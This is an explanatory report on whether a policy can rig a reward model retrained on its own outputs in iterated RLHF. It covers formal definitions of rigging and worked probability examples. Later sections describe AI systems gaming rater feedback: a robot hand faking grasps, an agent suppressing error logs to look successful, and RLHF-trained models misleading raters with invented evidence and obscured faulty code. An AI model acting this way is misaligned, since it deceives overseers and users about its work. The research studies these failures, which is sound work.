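# Whether a policy can rig a reward model that is retrained on its own outputs

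## Retrained reward models and the definition of rigging

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour. People compare the system's outputs and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. RLHF is a standard step in making the language models behind chatbots.

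After training the system, developers often collect preferences on its new outputs, retrain the reward model, and train the system again. From the second round on, the system's own outputs are part of the data that determines its training target. This may be harmless, just as a pupil can choose which questions to ask without changing the right answers. It may also let the system shift the target towards something easier to achieve. Theorists of learning agents have developed exact definitions that distinguish these possibilities and apply to RLHF with some adjustment.

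### Policies, reward models and the loop between them

A policy is a rule for choosing outputs or actions. A language model is a policy because, given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. Training shifts those probabilities. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score r(x, y). Higher scores stand for better responses.

People usually find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give either one a consistent mark out of ten, so developers mostly collect comparisons. The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt x, it sets

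P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁))).

Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of three points to about 95. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) likens this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other. Developers fit the reward model by searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on score differences.

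The formula assumes a rater model, which describes how feedback depends on what is good and how raters err. In the Bradley-Terry model, raters have one hidden score for each response, and they err often when two responses are close and almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues modify this by adding a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, on the grounds that people make some mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

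The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so the comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. Adding five points to the score of every response to a given prompt, for example, changes no predicted preference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt also lead to the same best policy, at least under the objective that RLHF normally uses. This free constant will matter in defining what it means for a reward model to have moved.

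The 2017 experiments already ran as a loop. A policy played Atari games or steered simulated robots, a person compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, with the three processes running side by side. For language models, developers tend to work in separate rounds, which goes by the name of iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, lay out a round roughly like this:

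1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a set.
2. Raters mark the better response. (In their experiments a larger reward model stands in for the raters.)
3. The developers combine the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds, or keep only the new ones, and refit the reward model.
4. The policy trains to raise its score, minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy it started from.

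The cycle is repeated because its last step, training the policy, pushes the policy towards responses unlike the ones in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are close to guesswork. The policy can then reach high scores with responses that raters would not like, a failure that researchers call overoptimisation. Refitting the reward model with new comparisons of the policy's current outputs makes its scores more reliable for those kinds of responses. Christiano and colleagues likewise found that collecting feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Refitting on the policy's own outputs therefore began as a remedy for one kind of gaming, but it also lets the policy affect the data used to train the next reward model.

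### What makes a process count as learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns what its reward is while pursuing it. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this a fixed number of times. The full record of actions and observations is a complete history, h. The policy π picks the actions, and the environment μ supplies the observations. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior ξ that gives a probability to each candidate. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history.

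A reward learning process, written ρ, is a rule that turns every complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The definition covers both asking an expert and following an instruction to maximise whatever reward is written in a certain envelope an hour from now, even though the agent can get to the envelope first and write the note itself. Armstrong and colleagues offer two conditions for telling such cases apart.

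The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This requires some rule η that attaches reward functions to environments, such that for every reward function and every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The second factor on the right is an ordinary update of beliefs about the environment, based on the history. The first factor specifies which reward function goes with which environment, and it does not include the agent's actions. Under such a process, an agent's actions can affect how much it learns about its reward function but cannot change what that function is.

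The weaker condition looks only at averages. Reward functions take numbers as values, so one can average them. Let E(h) be the average reward function that the process yields after history h, with each candidate weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any unfinished history g onwards, the quantity

Σ over h of P(h | g, π, ξ) × E(h)

is the same for every policy π. If some policy changes it, the process is riggable. A patient with an unopened envelope of test results is in an unriggable position. Opening it may bring good news or bad, but the decision to open it does not make good news any more likely.

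Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. To prove this, we average both sides of the equation for an uninfluenceable process over the histories that a policy might produce after g. The only term on the right that varies with the history is P(μ | h, ξ), the updated belief in each environment. By the rules of probability, its average is the present belief, P(μ | g, ξ), whichever observations the agent seeks. The right side is then a sum over environments that doesn't depend on the policy. The converse is false, as the next example shows.

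### A child asks for career advice

The running example in Armstrong and colleagues is a child choosing whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, but not both, and takes the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child's reward function from then on is the one for bankers, which gives a reward of 10. If the answer is "doctor", it is the one for doctors, which gives only 1 because that career is harder. In what follows, the learning rule stays fixed and only the child's beliefs about the parents change.

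| What the child believes | Average result of asking the mother | Average result of asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate fair coin toss | Half banker, half doctor | Half banker, half doctor | Unriggable but influenceable |
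| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

When the parents agree, the answer is fixed before the child asks, and the child can learn it from either parent. But if they disagree and the child already knows what each will say, it learns nothing by asking and simply chooses its career by choosing which parent to ask.

The middle row needs an argument because the averages show no sign of a problem. If some rule η attached reward functions to environments in the required way, it would have to attach one to the world in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother still thinks this world is as likely as the one in which both would say banker, yet the process has settled on banker with certainty. So η must attach banker to both worlds. The same reasoning for a child who hears "doctor" from the father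 implies that η must attach doctor to the world where the parents disagree. It cannot attach both, so no such η exists. In that world, the child's choice of parent determines the result, but averaging over other worlds hides this.

The learning rule was the same in all three rows, so the rule alone doesn't determine whether a process is riggable. That also depends on what the agent may assume about its environment, and in RLHF the raters are a large part of that environment. Two companies could run identical fitting code and only one of them have a riggable process, because their raters respond differently to what a policy shows them.

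A chess example shows the difference between the two conditions. A fair coin decides both which colour an agent plays and how it is rewarded. On heads it plays white and earns a point if white wins; on tails it plays black and earns a point if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards assigned to heads and tails, but not the colours. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap the agent earns its point whenever its opponent wins, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. An agent that maximises its expected reward will therefore make the swap and then try to lose. The swap doesn't affect the average because it changes which reward goes with which colour, while the probability of each reward stays the same.

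Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions if the set of possible environments is large enough. In the career example with coin-toss parents, the counterpart has to attach strange reward functions to the four worlds. Where both parents would say banker, the reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, a combination no parent proposed. Because an agent's best policy depends only on the averages, an agent with the counterpart behaves exactly like an agent with the original. The two conditions are therefore closely related algebraically, but switching the chess player to the counterpart would not make it try to win.

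### Acting against every candidate reward

In this setting, a policy's value is its expected reward under whichever reward function the process ends up with. An agent that maximises this value treats a gain from changing the reward function the same as a gain from doing better under the existing one. If the process is riggable, the agent may therefore have an incentive to influence which reward function results.

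Suppose the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career follows. Under the banker reward, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father 10. Under the doctor reward, the yields are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under both. But asking the mother makes the child a would-be banker with a reward of 9, while asking the father makes the child a would-be doctor with a reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty: the agent chooses an action that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn, because the action changes which of them is used to evaluate the result.

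They also prove that an agent maximising the value of an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. If the process is riggable, its reward functions can always be relabelled, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore not produce this behaviour with its original reward functions.

Small simulations quantify this. An agent moves on a grid of twelve squares, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. A second agent has a counterfactual reward, which depends on what the mother would say if asked, whether or not anyone asks her. When the mother is certain to say "banker", the second agent walks straight to the money and collects 9.9. The first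 agent also knows what she will say, but its reward changes only once it has heard her, so it walks to her before going to the money and collects 9.5.

When both parents are certain to say doctor, the first agent avoids them. Its reward stays an even mixture until it asks, so it goes for the money and receives 4.9. Under the doctor reward, which either parent would have named, that trip is worth −0.1. Unriggability prevents this evasion but not every problem. When the parents' answers are coin tosses, the agent asks the father because he lives nearer, and its expected reward is 5.2. If the mother's answer should count instead, its true expected reward is 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the agent that asks her. The simulations illustrate the theorems but do not show how often a large trained system would find such a strategy, since the agent here needed to explore only 36 states.

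Passing the stronger test does not make a process good either. An earlier post by Armstrong, *reward function learning the learning process*, points out that a reward that never changes is uninfluenceable, and so is the rule "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite". It also says that anything involving human feedback is generally both influenceable and riggable, because the agent's actions affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conclude that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If that is right, finding that some form of RLHF is riggable is of little use to a developer without knowing where the rigging occurs and how large it is. Armstrong's post says that a little rigging may be worth accepting in return for other advantages, and it calls for ways to measure and limit it.

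Papers on this subject use the same terms differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses "uninfluenceable" for a process whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) applies "influenceable" to people, whose preferences an AI system may change. From here on, "unriggable" and "influenceable" have the meanings Armstrong and colleagues give them. In this usage, changing the rater's mind is one of several ways a policy might influence what the reward model learns.

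### From a distribution to a single score

A reward model in RLHF produces one score for each response rather than a probability distribution over reward functions, so the definitions need adapting. The adaptation that follows is this report's own, not Armstrong and colleagues'.

For a retrained reward model, the history is the set of prompts, responses and rater choices at the time of refitting, and the learning process is the fitting procedure. Each history produces one reward model, so all averaging must be over histories. These vary because of chance in sampling responses, chance in the raters' choices, and uncertainty about what the raters are like.

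It would be a mistake to compare average scores directly. Since comparisons leave a constant free for each prompt, two reward models could differ by five points on every response and still agree about every preference, and a test on raw scores would report rigging where nothing of substance had changed. The quantity to compare is the gap between two responses to the same prompt. For a prompt x and responses y and y′, let

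D(π) = the expected value of r(x, y) − r(x, y′), after a refit on comparisons of π's outputs.

The refit is unriggable if D is the same for every policy π, whatever the prompt, the pair of responses and the data from earlier rounds, and riggable otherwise. Suppose that a detailed answer scores on average 0.4 points above a brief one after refits on one policy's outputs, and 1.1 points above it after refits on another's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters are predicted to prefer the detailed answer 60 per cent of the time in the first case and 75 per cent in the second. The refit is therefore riggable on that pair, by 0.7 points.

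Similarly, a refit meets the stronger condition of being uninfluenceable if there are facts about the raters that were settled before the policy wrote anything, and the gap in scores always equals the average value of those facts given the data. One such fact could be how often these raters would prefer the detailed answer if they saw both. By the partial converse, someone free to invent any facts can often construct a set that fits, so the test is meaningful only for facts that one could state about actual raters.

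Looking only at gaps within a prompt suits step 4 of the loop, where adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the best policy, but it doesn't suit a developer who pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest scorers as training data. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested this by subtracting from each score the average score of separate reference responses to the same prompt. This changed no ranking within a prompt, but the average helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six open reward models in the main test, by between 0.07 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 4. A policy that moved only these constants would pass the test on D and still change which outputs the developer keeps.

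Comparisons can also fail to determine the gap between two responses to the same prompt. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that comparisons determine relative scores only when a chain of them connects the items. If no chain links the detailed answer to the brief one, the reward model's gap between them depends on how the network generalises from other responses. The policy influences which responses are linked, because raters compare only what it writes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows when the choice of pairs matters even with unlimited data. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, the fit recovers those preferences on every pair that the data cover. If no set of scores can, the fit is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that occur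 more often, so a policy could shift the result by changing how often pairs occur, without misleading anyone.

### Three questions for every case

The definitions raise two questions about any system whose reward model is retrained on its outputs, and RLHF practice raises a third.

A policy rigs a retrained reward model if what the model learns depends on the policy in a way that no prior fact about the raters explains, as with the child whose parents toss coins. Affecting only how much the model learns is not rigging, since any choice of what to show the raters does that.

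The next question is whether the policy can change it on average, and the test is whether D changes. The chess player example shows that the answer can be no even when the answer to the first question is yes, and that this combination is not always safe.

The agent in the theorems knows how the process works and plans for the reward function it will have at the end. In iterated RLHF, a policy normally trains against a reward model that stays fixed within each round. The policy's outputs may tilt the next reward model even if training never favoured them for that effect. A steering incentive is a feature of training that does favour outputs for that effect. Without one, a riggable process can still drift, but the policy is under no pressure to push the drift in its own favour.

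## When refitting on chosen data is harmless: a worked calculation

A policy cannot rig its next reward model just by choosing what raters compare, if the learner correctly accounts for how the evidence arose. A small example that can be worked by hand shows why, and what has to go wrong for rigging to be possible.

### A plain answer and a flattering one

Suppose either response A or response B is better, each with a probability of 0.5. A rater compares them once and, if the policy writes both plainly, picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability that A is better rises to 0.8 if the rater picks A and falls to 0.2 if the rater picks B. The two picks are equally likely, so the updated probability averages 0.5, the same as at the start.

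Now the policy makes A flattering, for instance by praising the user's question, without making it a better answer. The rater picks A with probability 0.9 when A is better and 0.6 when it is not, which comes to 0.75 overall. A learner that still assumes 80 per cent accuracy goes to 0.8 or 0.2 as before, but it now goes to 0.8 three times out of four. Its expected belief in A is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

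A learner that uses the true rates gives less weight to a pick of A. The rater picks A in 45 per cent of all cases because A is better and in 30 per cent although it is not, so a pick of A raises the probability only to 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. A pick of B lowers it to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. The expected belief is then

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.5.

The flattery has rigged only the learner with the wrong rates. In the Bradley-Terry model, 80 per cent accuracy corresponds to a gap of 1.39 points between the better response and the worse one. With the wrong rates, the expected gap D between A and B is therefore 0 after plain answers and 0.42 after flattering ones. With the right rates it is 0 in both cases, but flattery still makes the learner less accurate. If it picks the response more likely to be better after one comparison, it is right 80 per cent of the time with plain answers and 65 per cent with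 flattering ones.

More data widens the gap between the learners. Suppose B is better, and ten raters who err independently compare it with the flattering A. On average, six will pick A and four will pick B. For the learner that assumes raters are 80 per cent accurate, each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by four, and each vote for B divides them by four, so it gives a 94 per cent probability that A is better. From the same votes, the learner with the true rates gives a probability of 4 per cent.

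### Why the average does not move

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The proof by Armstrong and colleagues that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable uses the same fact, that updated beliefs average out to the present belief. Updating divides by the probability of the data and averaging multiplies by it, so the two cancel. They don't cancel for the learner with the wrong rates, because it divides by one half for a pick of A, which actually happens three quarters of the time.

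The argument also covers a policy that decides when to stop. Suppose the answers are plain, and the policy stops submitting them once the probability that A is better reaches 0.8, or after three comparisons. The probability reaches 0.8 in 58 per cent of cases, against 50 per cent with a single comparison. But it ends at 0.2 in 16 per cent of cases, and at about 0.015 in the 26 per cent where all three votes go to B, so the average final probability is still 0.5.

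Statisticians call this optional stopping and have argued for decades about whether it matters. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes a simulation by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder. He generated 40,000 data sets, half from each of two hypotheses, and stopped adding to each set when the odds between the hypotheses reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. The odds were still accurate. Among data sets with odds of about 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had produced about 3.5 times as many as its rival.

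Salow reaches a similar conclusion about people in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, arguing that nobody can knowingly collect evidence in a way they expect to favour one answer, provided they reason well and forget nothing relevant. A juror who has heard only the prosecution expects a one-sided case, so they should become less sure of guilt if that case is weaker than expected. Salow also grants that someone who wants to be at least 90 per cent confident of something can improve their chances by stopping as soon as they get there. A steady average should therefore only partly reassure a developer. If the developer treats A as the winner once its probability reaches 0.8, the policy that stops early has raised A's chances of winning from 50 to 58 per cent without rigging anything.

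### When the policy knows more than the learner

These averages run over both possibilities, A better and B better. Within either one, the policy's choice does change the expected result, even for the learner with the true rates:

| Answers shown | Expected belief in A if A is better | Expected belief in A if B is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Flattering | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

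A policy that could tell which response was better might write plainly when A was better and flatter when B was. The learner's expected belief in A would then be the average of 0.68 and 0.44, or 0.56. The policy rigs this learner even though the learner has the right accuracy for each kind of answer, because the learner treats the choice between plain and flattering answers as uninformative. If the learner also modeled the policy's habit correctly, it would treat flattery as proof that B was better, and the average would return to 0.5.

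Most philosophers accept a requirement of total evidence. Kotzen's *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* describes this requirement as often including background information about how the evidence was collected. For a reward model, this would mean information about why the policy wrote what it wrote. Such information could plausibly matter, because a language model may well have learned things about the quality of its own answers that the reward model has not.

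### Honest raters and an output that nobody sees

Flattery works by misleading raters, but a policy can rig some learners even if every rating is honest. Suppose outputs of a certain kind have an average value of 1, and raters score them directly, with random errors that average 0. The learner adds up its n ratings and divides by n + 1, which shrinks its estimate towards 0 so that it doesn't overreact to a few ratings. The expected estimate is n/(n + 1), which is 0 with no ratings, 0.5 after one and 0.9 after nine.

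A policy can therefore keep the estimate low by never showing the output. If a rival output has a well-established score of 0.5, the unseen output ranks below it but would, on average, rank above it after nine ratings. The agent in the grid world benefited in much the same way when it avoided both parents so as not to learn that it should be a doctor.

Shrinking towards 1 instead fixes this and changes only the learner's starting assumption. The learner adds 1 to the sum of the ratings before dividing by n + 1, so the expected estimate is 1 however many ratings the policy allows.

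If the learner drops the starting assumption and simply averages the ratings, the policy can still bias the result. Suppose each rating is one point too high or one point too low with equal probability. If the policy shows an output a second time only when the first rating was too high, low first ratings are never corrected, and the expected average is a quarter of a point below the true value. If it repeats the output only when the first rating was too low, the expected average is a quarter of a point above. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that the bias is downward for a broad class of procedures that favour whatever has done well so far. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can go in either direction when the analyst also uses the data to choose when to stop and which option to report.

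### Three conditions

The calculations suggest that refitting on chosen data is harmless if the prior and the rater model are correct and the model is updated on all the data.

A correct prior gives each possibility the probability it really has before any ratings come in. Most statisticians ask less of a prior. De Heide and Grünwald discuss a popular prior for the bias of a coin that makes values within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as likely as values within 0.01 of one half. Anyone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the bias is in the first group and loses 100 cents if it is in the second. They asked several Bayesians who use this prior, and most declined the bet. In their simulations with such default priors, results were mostly reasonable when the sample size was fixed in advance, but not when the decision to stop depended on the data. So a slightly wrong prior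 may do little harm until something starts choosing the data.

A correct rater model gives the true probability of each choice for every kind of output the policy might show. In the flattery example, the learner that assumed 80 per cent accuracy had the right prior and used all the data, and failed only because its rater model was wrong. Finding out how far real raters depart from the usual models requires measurement.

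Updating on all the data means that no answer can be dropped because of its content. In the example with plain answers, suppose that whenever the first rater picks B, the developer's software discards the vote, asks a second rater and passes on only the second vote. The learner then receives "A" 66 per cent of the time, and its expected belief in A is about 0.60. Users who leave feedback only when they are pleased would have a similar effect without any software. The learner must also take into account how the data came about, as the example of the policy with private knowledge showed.

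These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two errors can happen to cancel. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) proves versions of the harmlessness result in a very general setting, but still concludes that performance in practice depends on details of the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis.

### Choosing comparisons on purpose

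Developers often want chosen data. In active learning, the learner picks the questions whose answers are likely to be most informative. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 method for RLHF did this by training several reward models and asking people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

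*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) develops a more formal rule: choose the question whose answer should most reduce uncertainty about the hypotheses. In the example above, a comparison of plain answers provides 0.28 bits of information and one with a flattering A provides only 0.09, so a learner using the true rates would choose the plain comparison. A learner that assumes 80 per cent accuracy throughout would score the two equally, so the rule would not steer it away from the flattering answer.

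*PILAF* (2025), a method for picking response pairs while the policy trains, cut annotation and computing costs by more than 40 per cent in one iterated set-up, with a reward model standing in for human raters. This kind of choice is harmless under the three conditions because it depends only on data the learner already has. But the conditions still have to hold. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992), an early work on rules for choosing data, warns that such rules all assume the true hypothesis is among those under consideration, and that this "may prove to be their main weakness". For deep reward models, many methods also use local approximations to the model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, says that nobody has fully studied how good these are.

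One could try to undo the effect of choosing the data by giving more weight to examples that were unlikely to be chosen. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives weights that remove the bias from the training objective. With a straight-line model, the weights brought the fit close to the one that labelling all the data would have given. With a neural network of about 80,000 parameters that classified images of digits, they slightly reduced accuracy, because the bias from choosing hard examples had partly offset the network's overfitting. The correction also requires every candidate to have some chance of being chosen, so it cannot fully correct the bias from an output that the policy never shows.

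### What a neural reward model lacks

The usual way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible under the model. A neural network fitted this way doesn't fully meet any of the three conditions, but it comes closer to some than to others.

Maximum likelihood uses no prior, but in practice the network's design, starting weights and length of training influence its scores partly as a prior would. So does weight decay, a common penalty that pulls the weights towards zero and tends to shrink the gaps between scores, much as the learner above shrank its estimates. Nobody sets these to match what raters are likely to think. If a policy avoids some kind of output, the network has to extrapolate that output's score, and it could err in either direction.

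The rater model also fails to account for flattery. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states the usual assumption that raters' random errors follow one standard distribution for every prompt and response. A response that wins votes by flattery breaks this assumption, and the fit can represent the extra votes only as a higher score. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from the related finding that reward models learn to exploit surface cues that predict raters' choices.

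Even raters who never err are not enough. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study a common way of building comparisons, in which the policy writes N responses and a rater picks the best. In their simplest version, the developer pairs the winner with another response drawn separately from the same policy. With unlimited data and no single response very common, their formula for the learned gap between responses y and y′ becomes approximately

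r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = (N − 1) × ln(F(y) / F(y′)),

where F(y) is the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. Take N = 4 and a response y better than 90 per cent of what the policy writes. If y′ is better than 45 per cent, the gap is 2.1 points. If another policy writes fewer poor responses, so that y′ is better than only 30 per cent, the gap is 3.3. The ranking is right both times, but D has changed by 1.2 points with perfect raters, so the refit is riggable. The size of the gap matters because the policy's training weighs gains in score against a penalty for drifting.

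The condition on data is the easiest of the three to come close to meeting, because a developer can keep every comparison from every round. The fit still doesn't account for why the policy wrote those responses and not others, and developers who keep only the newest comparisons lose some of the information they had.

Shrinking towards the wrong value matters less as ratings accumulate, provided that the policy keeps showing the output. More data does less to correct a wrong rater model. In the simulations in Pukdee and colleagues' earlier paper on pairwise data, the average error in predicted preferences after 131,072 comparisons had fallen to 2.8 percentage points when the raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula, but was still 6.6 points when they did not. In the flattery example, additional votes only make the learner with the wrong rates more certain of the wrong answer.

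## Raters who misjudge what the policy shows them

In the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, one robot had to grasp objects. People watched clips of its attempts and chose the one that looked closer to success. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this behavior and how the developers fixed it, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

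The training loop can produce such behaviour without any plan to deceive. Early on, the hand moves mostly at random, and in some clips it happens to stop in front of the object. Raters usually prefer these clips to ones where the hand is visibly off to the side, because they look like a grasp. When the reward model is next retrained on those choices, it learns to score that hand position higher. The policy then learns to put its hand there more often, so raters see more such clips and approve those too.

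If raters prefer the false grasp to a visible miss 90 per cent of the time, the retrained reward model will score the false grasp 2.2 points higher under the Bradley-Terry formula. The two should score the same, because neither hand holds anything. A real grasp looks the same as a false one from the camera's position, so it scores no higher, and the policy has little reason to learn the harder skill. The allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers does not help, because it is the same for every pair of clips, while these errors all favour one kind of clip.

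### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot hand fooled people because they couldn't see all of the scene that the policy could act on. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF learns in such cases. In the paper's model, the policy has full access to its environment, while a rater sees only some observations, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about what happened and judges each output by its average value under that belief. Otherwise, the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

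Let G(s) be the true worth of a course of events s, and let o(s) be what the rater sees of it. Let B(s′ | o) be the probability that a rater who sees o gives to the course of events s′. The worth that s appears to have is then

G_obs(s) = Σ over s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′).

If the same events always produce the same observations, a developer who collects unlimited comparisons but wrongly assumes that raters see everything will learn G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Training then pushes the policy to do whatever looks best to the raters.

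In the paper's main example, a software agent must install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics cards. Installing the driver is worth 1 and installing CUDA is worth another 10, but a failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which subtracts another 1 because the user dislikes it. The rater sees only the log. If the log shows that the driver was installed and doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver, or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the rater thinks these are equally likely.

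| What happened after the driver was in place | True worth | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed successfully | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed and the log showed the error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stopped without trying CUDA | 1 | −2 |

The last two rows produce the same log, so each appears to be worth the average of −5 and 1. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs openly both earns and appears to earn 3.5 on average. An agent that suppresses errors earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so RLHF selects it. With these rewards, RLHF selects the error-suppressing agent whenever the rater assigns a hidden failure a probability below five sixths.

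Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if, compared with a truly optimal policy, it looks better and raters overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, a policy gives up real value so that raters will underestimate it less. This can happen in the same example if CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten and the rater is 90 per cent sure that silence means a hidden failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the driver. Its true value is 1, but this rater puts it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with open logging has a true value of −2.5, and the rater estimates it correctly. RLHF therefore selects an agent that attempts an installation likely to fail, because a visible error message proves that the agent hid nothing.

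Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their proof assumes unlimited data and raters who are consistent apart from their limited view. They call that assumption optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

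Giving the learner a correct model of the raters helps, but not always. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy. A learner given a correct model of what raters would believe on seeing each log found the best policy in three of them. In the other, which uses the same numbers as the table, it still chose to suppress errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent has switched off error messages, so the learner can infer only the average value of the two kinds of success from raters' comparisons. A reward function that gives high reward to success with the messages switched off can therefore fit every choice the raters make, and more feedback of this kind can't rule it out.

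A later theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes modelling what raters believe and assigning their feedback to the behaviour they thought had occurred. A vote for the false grasp would then count as a vote for grasping, as the rater intended. *RLHS* (2025) points out that people can also misjudge a conversation when nothing about it is hidden, because they rate it before they know how acting on it will turn out.

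### Readers and programmers against the clock

Raters can also misjudge an output because they have too little time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with people on two tasks where the right answer was known. In the first, a language model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, were given the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

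Raters judged outputs on 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For question answering, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model built from earlier human judgments of such arguments, and another on a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

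| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the change there comes from how the wrong outputs were presented. The trained policy backed its wrong answers with more convincing quotations and statistics, some of them invented, and it contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote. Raters of programs spent slightly longer on the trained policy's work, so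 a drop in their effort does not explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, approval of wrong outputs rose much less.

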